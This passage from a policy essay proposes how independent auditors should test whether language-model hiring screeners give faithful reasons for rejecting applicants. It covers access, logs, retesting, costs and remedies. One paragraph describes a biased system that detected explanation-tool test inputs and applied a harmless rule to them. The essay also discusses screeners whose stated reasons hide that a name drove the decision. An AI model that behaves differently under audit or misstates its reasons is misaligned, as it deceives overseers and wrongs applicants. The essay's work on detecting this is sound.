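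In many screeners, a third company supplies the language model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examined what the AI Act requires of a company that builds a recruitment system on someone else's model. That company is responsible for the finished system but depends on the model's supplier for much of the technical evidence. When that evidence is missing, the employer is less able to oversee the system. A counterfactual test reduces this problem because it needs no information about the model's internals, but the company still needs to know when the supplier changes the model.

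New York's independence rules for bias auditors would be a reasonable minimum, but they don't cover the software auditors use. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading audits on these points, and gives its lowest grade to audits in which nominally independent testers use the audited company's family of models and the company can rewrite the logs. An auditor who uses language models to read rationales should therefore include at least one model from a different developer.

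A legislature must also choose between a fixed test and a flexible one. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends that organisations justify their own methods and benchmarks, because what matters varies between settings and a predefined procedure may miss it. The audit is about fairness, but the point also applies to explanations. But a provider free to choose its method can choose one that makes its results look good. The regulator could set a minimum for each use, covering protected characteristics, the reasons most often cited, and pass marks. The provider would then add factors specific to its product and justify them before testing.

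### What access the tester gets

Suppose a group of rejected applicants pool their CVs, results and explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked whether an auditor in that position could tell if the explanations were true. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that covers similar cases, such as "payroll applicants who have never led a team are rejected". The auditor receives a random sample of cases, cannot submit any, and checks the rule against the other cases it covers.

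They prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of cases an explanation covers. If Daniel's explanation covers one applicant in 1,000, an auditor who wants 59 relevant comparisons has to collect about 59,000 applications. Coverage can also shrink very quickly as the number of inputs grows. In one of their examples, a simple linear explanation of a model with *d* inputs either is wrong about at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of all cases. With 20 inputs, that maximum is less than one case in a billion.

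Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify such explanations by themselves and that an auditor needs more access to the model. *XAudit* (2022) studies a related question, how far explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to examine a model. Its worst-case results are discouraging, but in its experiments explanations cut the average number significantly. Neither result applies directly to a language model's rationales, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof covers methods like LIME but not SHAP. Still, rejected applicants would also have too few cases to compare, because they are unlikely to find someone who matches Daniel in everything except his name.

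An auditor who can submit altered cases doesn't have to wait for a real applicant who differs in the way being tested. For 59 comparisons, the auditor needs 59 CVs and an altered copy of each. A rule should therefore guarantee auditors at least the right to run the system on cases they choose. Access to the model's internals can be useful but needn't be compulsory.

The access also has to be realistic. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a biased system detected the artificial inputs that explanation tools generate and applied a different, harmless rule to them. A vendor could do the same if it knew which CVs came from an auditor. The auditor should therefore submit believable CVs through the employer's own account, without announcing when the test will run. The auditor can run the CVs against a copy of a closed vacancy so that no real candidate loses an interview.

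**Trade secrets.** Vendors have a serious reason to resist such access. A competitor that collected enough of a product's answers could train an imitation of it, and applicants who learned which words raise a score would put them in their CVs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg themselves expect strong resistance to any rule that makes companies publish valuable models.

An auditor who submits CVs sees only the decisions and reasons that paying customers already see. The rule can limit the number of runs, bind the auditor to confidentiality and ban auditors from working on competing products. A court can hear disputes over secrets in confidence, as the GDPR already allows. The exact test CVs should stay private to prevent gaming, but the auditor should still publish how often the reasons were false.

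### Which records companies keep

In a discrimination case against Workday, a US company that sells hiring software, the records needed for a test belong to different organisations. Derek Mobley and others allege that Workday's screening tools are more likely to reject applicants who are African American, disabled or over 40. One tool measures how well an applicant's skills match a job. The plaintiffs asked Workday for the results of its bias tests and for data on the people who had applied for jobs with its customers.

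On 29 May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California refused both requests, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, a law firm's summary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. Workday did not control the applicants' data, because the company had no legal right to obtain it from customers on demand. Under Workday's standard contract, the customer owns its content, according to another law firm, CDF Labor Law (2026). Yet some of the organisations the plaintiffs had approached for data told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work together on a solution.

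The judge treated the bias tests as confidential legal advice. Workday had said its lawyers selected the data, the tests were done to get legal advice rather than for business use, and it hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had also published a fact sheet saying it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests didn't oblige it to disclose them.

The plaintiffs won access to the reports Workday files with the US government about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools as its customers. The allegations remain unproven, and Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* covers a later ruling that allowed only part of the case to proceed.

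The dispute is about unequal results rather than false reasons, but someone testing explanations would need many of the same records. If Daniel's employer held his CV and the vendor held the prompt and the model version, neither could repeat his assessment without the other. A vendor could also have its lawyers run a faithfulness test, keep a bad result confidential and still advertise that it tests its explanations. A duty to file results with a regulator would make that harder, since the judge counted the absence of any such filing in Workday's favour.

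The rule should therefore list the records and name a holder for each.

| Record | Likely holder | What it allows a tester to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CV as submitted, and the text the model received | Employer and vendor | Find errors made when extracting the text |
| Job description, prompt and settings | Employer and vendor | Rebuild the conditions of the decision |
| Versions of the model and other software | Vendor and its supplier | Rerun the right system |
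| Score and decision | Both | Compare them with the rerun |
| Reasons as the model wrote them, and as issued | Vendor and employer | See whether shortening removed a factor |
| Changes made by staff | Employer | Separate the software's decision from a person's |

A shared reference number would let a tester match the two sets of records. The AI Act doesn't settle these details. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, reads it as setting minimum log content for only one kind of listed high-risk system, remote biometric identification. The European Commission asked the standards bodies to fill in the logging requirements, but told them only to cover everything in the Act's article on logging. The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes signs of a hazard or of a substantial modification among the events to log. Only the part on biometric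 systems has headings for the input data and the people who reviewed a result.

Once these duties apply, in December 2027, providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years but can delete its logs after six months, as Mahale notes. Someone who challenges a decision after a year might find a full description of the screener but no record of their own case. The logs also don't have to be tamper-evident, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*. One inexpensive protection is to give the regulator a hash of each record, a short code computed from the file, on the day of the decision. If anyone alters the record later, it will no longer match the hash.

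Mahale proposes twelve requirements for AI systems that work in several steps, including records of each step's inputs and outputs, of software versions, and of outside information the system read. Half of them change what a company records without increasing the amount. Another, a record of how the system generated its random choices, has no overhead if engineers plan for it but is impossible to add afterwards. No company has tried the full list. An auditor of a CV screener can make up for a missing record of random choices by running each CV many times, but still needs the model itself. If the supplier withdraws the version used in Daniel's case, nobody can rerun the case, even with perfect records. The rule should require suppliers to keep old versions available to testers for as long as the records last, or to give enough notice for a final test.

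Keeping CVs for longer reduces applicants' privacy. Data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, so the retention period should match the time people have to bring a claim. After that, a company can delete the CVs and keep its test results.

### When to test again

An annual test is easy to enforce, but a vendor might change its model the following week. A rule that required a full test after every change would catch this, but vendors would be slower to fix faults. The rule would also have to define a change. A new model clearly counts, and so should a new prompt, a new kind of job, or new software for reading CVs, but not a different typeface on the recruiter's screen.

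A combination of the two would work better. The provider runs a full test every year and whenever it replaces the model. After smaller changes, it reruns the screener on a fixed set of CVs and their altered copies, and runs a full test if the decisions or reasons change. The provider should keep part of the set from the engineers who adjust the screener, or they may fit it to the test CVs.

An employer can't start this process if it doesn't know anything has changed. Contracts should therefore oblige the model's supplier to tell the vendor about new versions, and the vendor to tell the employer. Running a few unedited CVs every week is a useful backup in case one of them forgets.

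### What one test costs

This estimate covers testing one CV screener on one kind of job. The auditor takes 500 CVs and changes ten factors in each, one at a time. This gives 11 versions of each CV, including the original, and running every version twice takes 11,000 runs. The auditor then picks 100 cases to label individually and runs the original and changed versions 20 times each, which adds 4,000 runs. The estimate assumes that the language model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word, and that an expert costs $150 per hour.

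| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the screener | 15,000 runs, each with 3,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | $600 |
| Writing and checking altered CVs | 5,000 copies, each with 5,500 tokens in and 1,700 out | $350 |
| Reading the reasons with two judge models | 2,000 readings, each with 1,500 tokens in and 200 out | $25 |
| Expert time | 120 hours | $18,000 |
| Total | | $18,975 |

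The 120 hours consist of 20 for choosing factors and writing the specification, 25 for inspecting altered CVs, 30 for labelling reasons by hand to check the judges, 15 for reading disputed cases, and 30 for analysis and a report. These are guesses, and a first attempt could easily take twice as long. The total depends much less on the price of the models, and would rise to about $28,000 if they cost ten times as much.

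The vendor's charges could matter more. At $1 per CV, the 15,000 runs would cost $15,000 instead of $600, so the rule should limit what vendors charge auditors to the vendor's own cost of doing the runs. A repeat test would be cheaper, at about $5,000 with 30 hours of expert time, because the auditor can reuse the CVs and the specification.

The $19,000 cost comes to 19 cents per applicant for a vendor whose screener assesses 100,000 people a year, and $95 per applicant for an employer with 200 applicants. This difference is the main reason to require the provider to run the full test and small employers to run only a short check of their own settings.

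**Outcome tests.** Some people would rather spend the money on testing outcomes, as a bias audit does, because a wrong or discriminatory decision does more harm than a wrong reason. If a tool makes good decisions and treats groups equally, its poor explanations may harm few people. A regulator that could afford only one kind of test and cared mainly about discrimination should probably test outcomes.

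However, good overall results can hide many individual problems. In the earlier example of 500 CVs, names changed dozens of decisions but barely moved the impact ratio. If the reasons never mentioned names, the affected applicants could not contest what had happened. Testing faithfulness also doesn't mean giving up on testing outcomes, because a faithfulness test includes an outcome test. Runs on CVs that are identical except for the name show both whether the reasons mention the name and whether the screener favours one sex.

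### What companies publish

A published result should include the specification, the pass marks, the version tested, the auditor, the date, the kinds of case, and the number of cases and runs. For each factor, it should state how often the decision changed and give the omission rate both for changed decisions and for everyone tested. Journalists, unions and rival vendors might read the result even if applicants never do.

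Publication rules can fail if companies choose which results to release, as some did with New York's bias audits. To prevent this, auditors could enter each test in a public register before running it, so that a missing result would be visible. They should also report any departures from the registered plan. In his study of explanations of a model's internals, Mahale kept a dated list of departures that he could add to but not edit. For each one, he recorded whether he had decided on it before or after seeing the result it affected.

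### What follows from a failed test

When a kind of reason fails the test, the deployer should first stop issuing it. The deployer may be able to keep using the decisions while the provider repairs the explanations, but it should not do so if the test showed that the decisions themselves depended on something unlawful, such as Daniel's name.

People who have already received false reasons should hear about it, but a test on a sample doesn't identify them. The employer can find many of them if it has kept its records. Suppose it rejected 2,000 people in a year. Running each CV ten times as submitted and ten times with a different name takes 40,000 runs, which costs $1,600 on the assumptions above. It then repeats the test on cases that seem to have changed, to weed out those that did so by chance. Anyone whose result clearly depended on the name could receive a notice like this:

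> On 3 March we told you that we had rejected your application because you lacked team leadership. That reason was wrong. Adding leadership experience to your application did not change our software's result, but changing your first name did. If you reply by 30 June, a recruiter who has not seen the earlier result will reconsider your application.

Time limits for appeals and legal claims should restart on the date of the notice, because people like Daniel used their first appeal to argue against the wrong reason. If the job has gone to someone else, the employer may be able to offer only an interview for the next vacancy, and a court may have to decide on compensation. A hospital should warn its clinicians immediately and look first for patients whom the tool rated less urgent. Where records are missing or results are unclear, the best substitute is a general notice to everyone who received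 that kind of reason, although it will worry some people whose reasons were true.

A notice like Daniel's is likely to prompt a discrimination claim, which gives companies a motive to design tests that find nothing. Keeping the results secret, as Regulation B does for some voluntary tests, would weaken that motive but hide the evidence from people who need it. Smaller fines for companies that report and correct their own failures would give them some reason to test honestly, and people could still bring claims.

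If explanations fail the check, the simplest response is to stop issuing reasons written by language models. Some would prohibit them from the start, arguing that the text is optional and makes a decision look better founded than it may be. On this view, removing the text ends the deception at once, without auditors, pass marks or arguments over what counts as a mention.

Giving no explanation is a respectable choice where no law requires reasons, and the rule should permit it. It doesn't work for a lender that must state its principal reasons, or for a company that must explain an automated decision under the GDPR. They would need another source of reasons, and a clerk's guess from the file about why the software refused someone would be no better. Language models' explanations also help people predict what the models will do, so a general ban would discard some true information along with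 the false. Nor would silence change the decisions. The screener would still reject Daniel for his name, and people would have one less piece of evidence to test.

### A model clause

The clause below puts these choices into about 120 words.

A verification requirement would cover systems that give reasons for significant decisions about individuals. Under it, an independent auditor must test whether those reasons report what drives the decisions. The tests must take place before the provider supplies the system, after any material change, and at least yearly. The auditor must file the faithfulness specification and pass marks before testing, and may submit altered cases to the system as deployed. The provider and deployer must keep inputs, settings, versions, decisions and reasons as issued for three years, and give the auditor and regulator access to them. The provider must publish all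 results, including failures. If the system fails, the deployer must stop issuing the affected reasons, tell people who received false ones, and offer them a new decision by a person.

The regulator would have to define "significant" and "material change", set minimum pass marks for each use, and decide how to treat small employers and models simple enough to recompute by hand. "As deployed" means with the deployer's own prompt and settings, so a vendor whose customers use its screener in very different ways would need more than one test. Three years balances privacy against the time people need to discover a false reason and act on it. A country with longer time limits for discrimination claims should choose a longer period.
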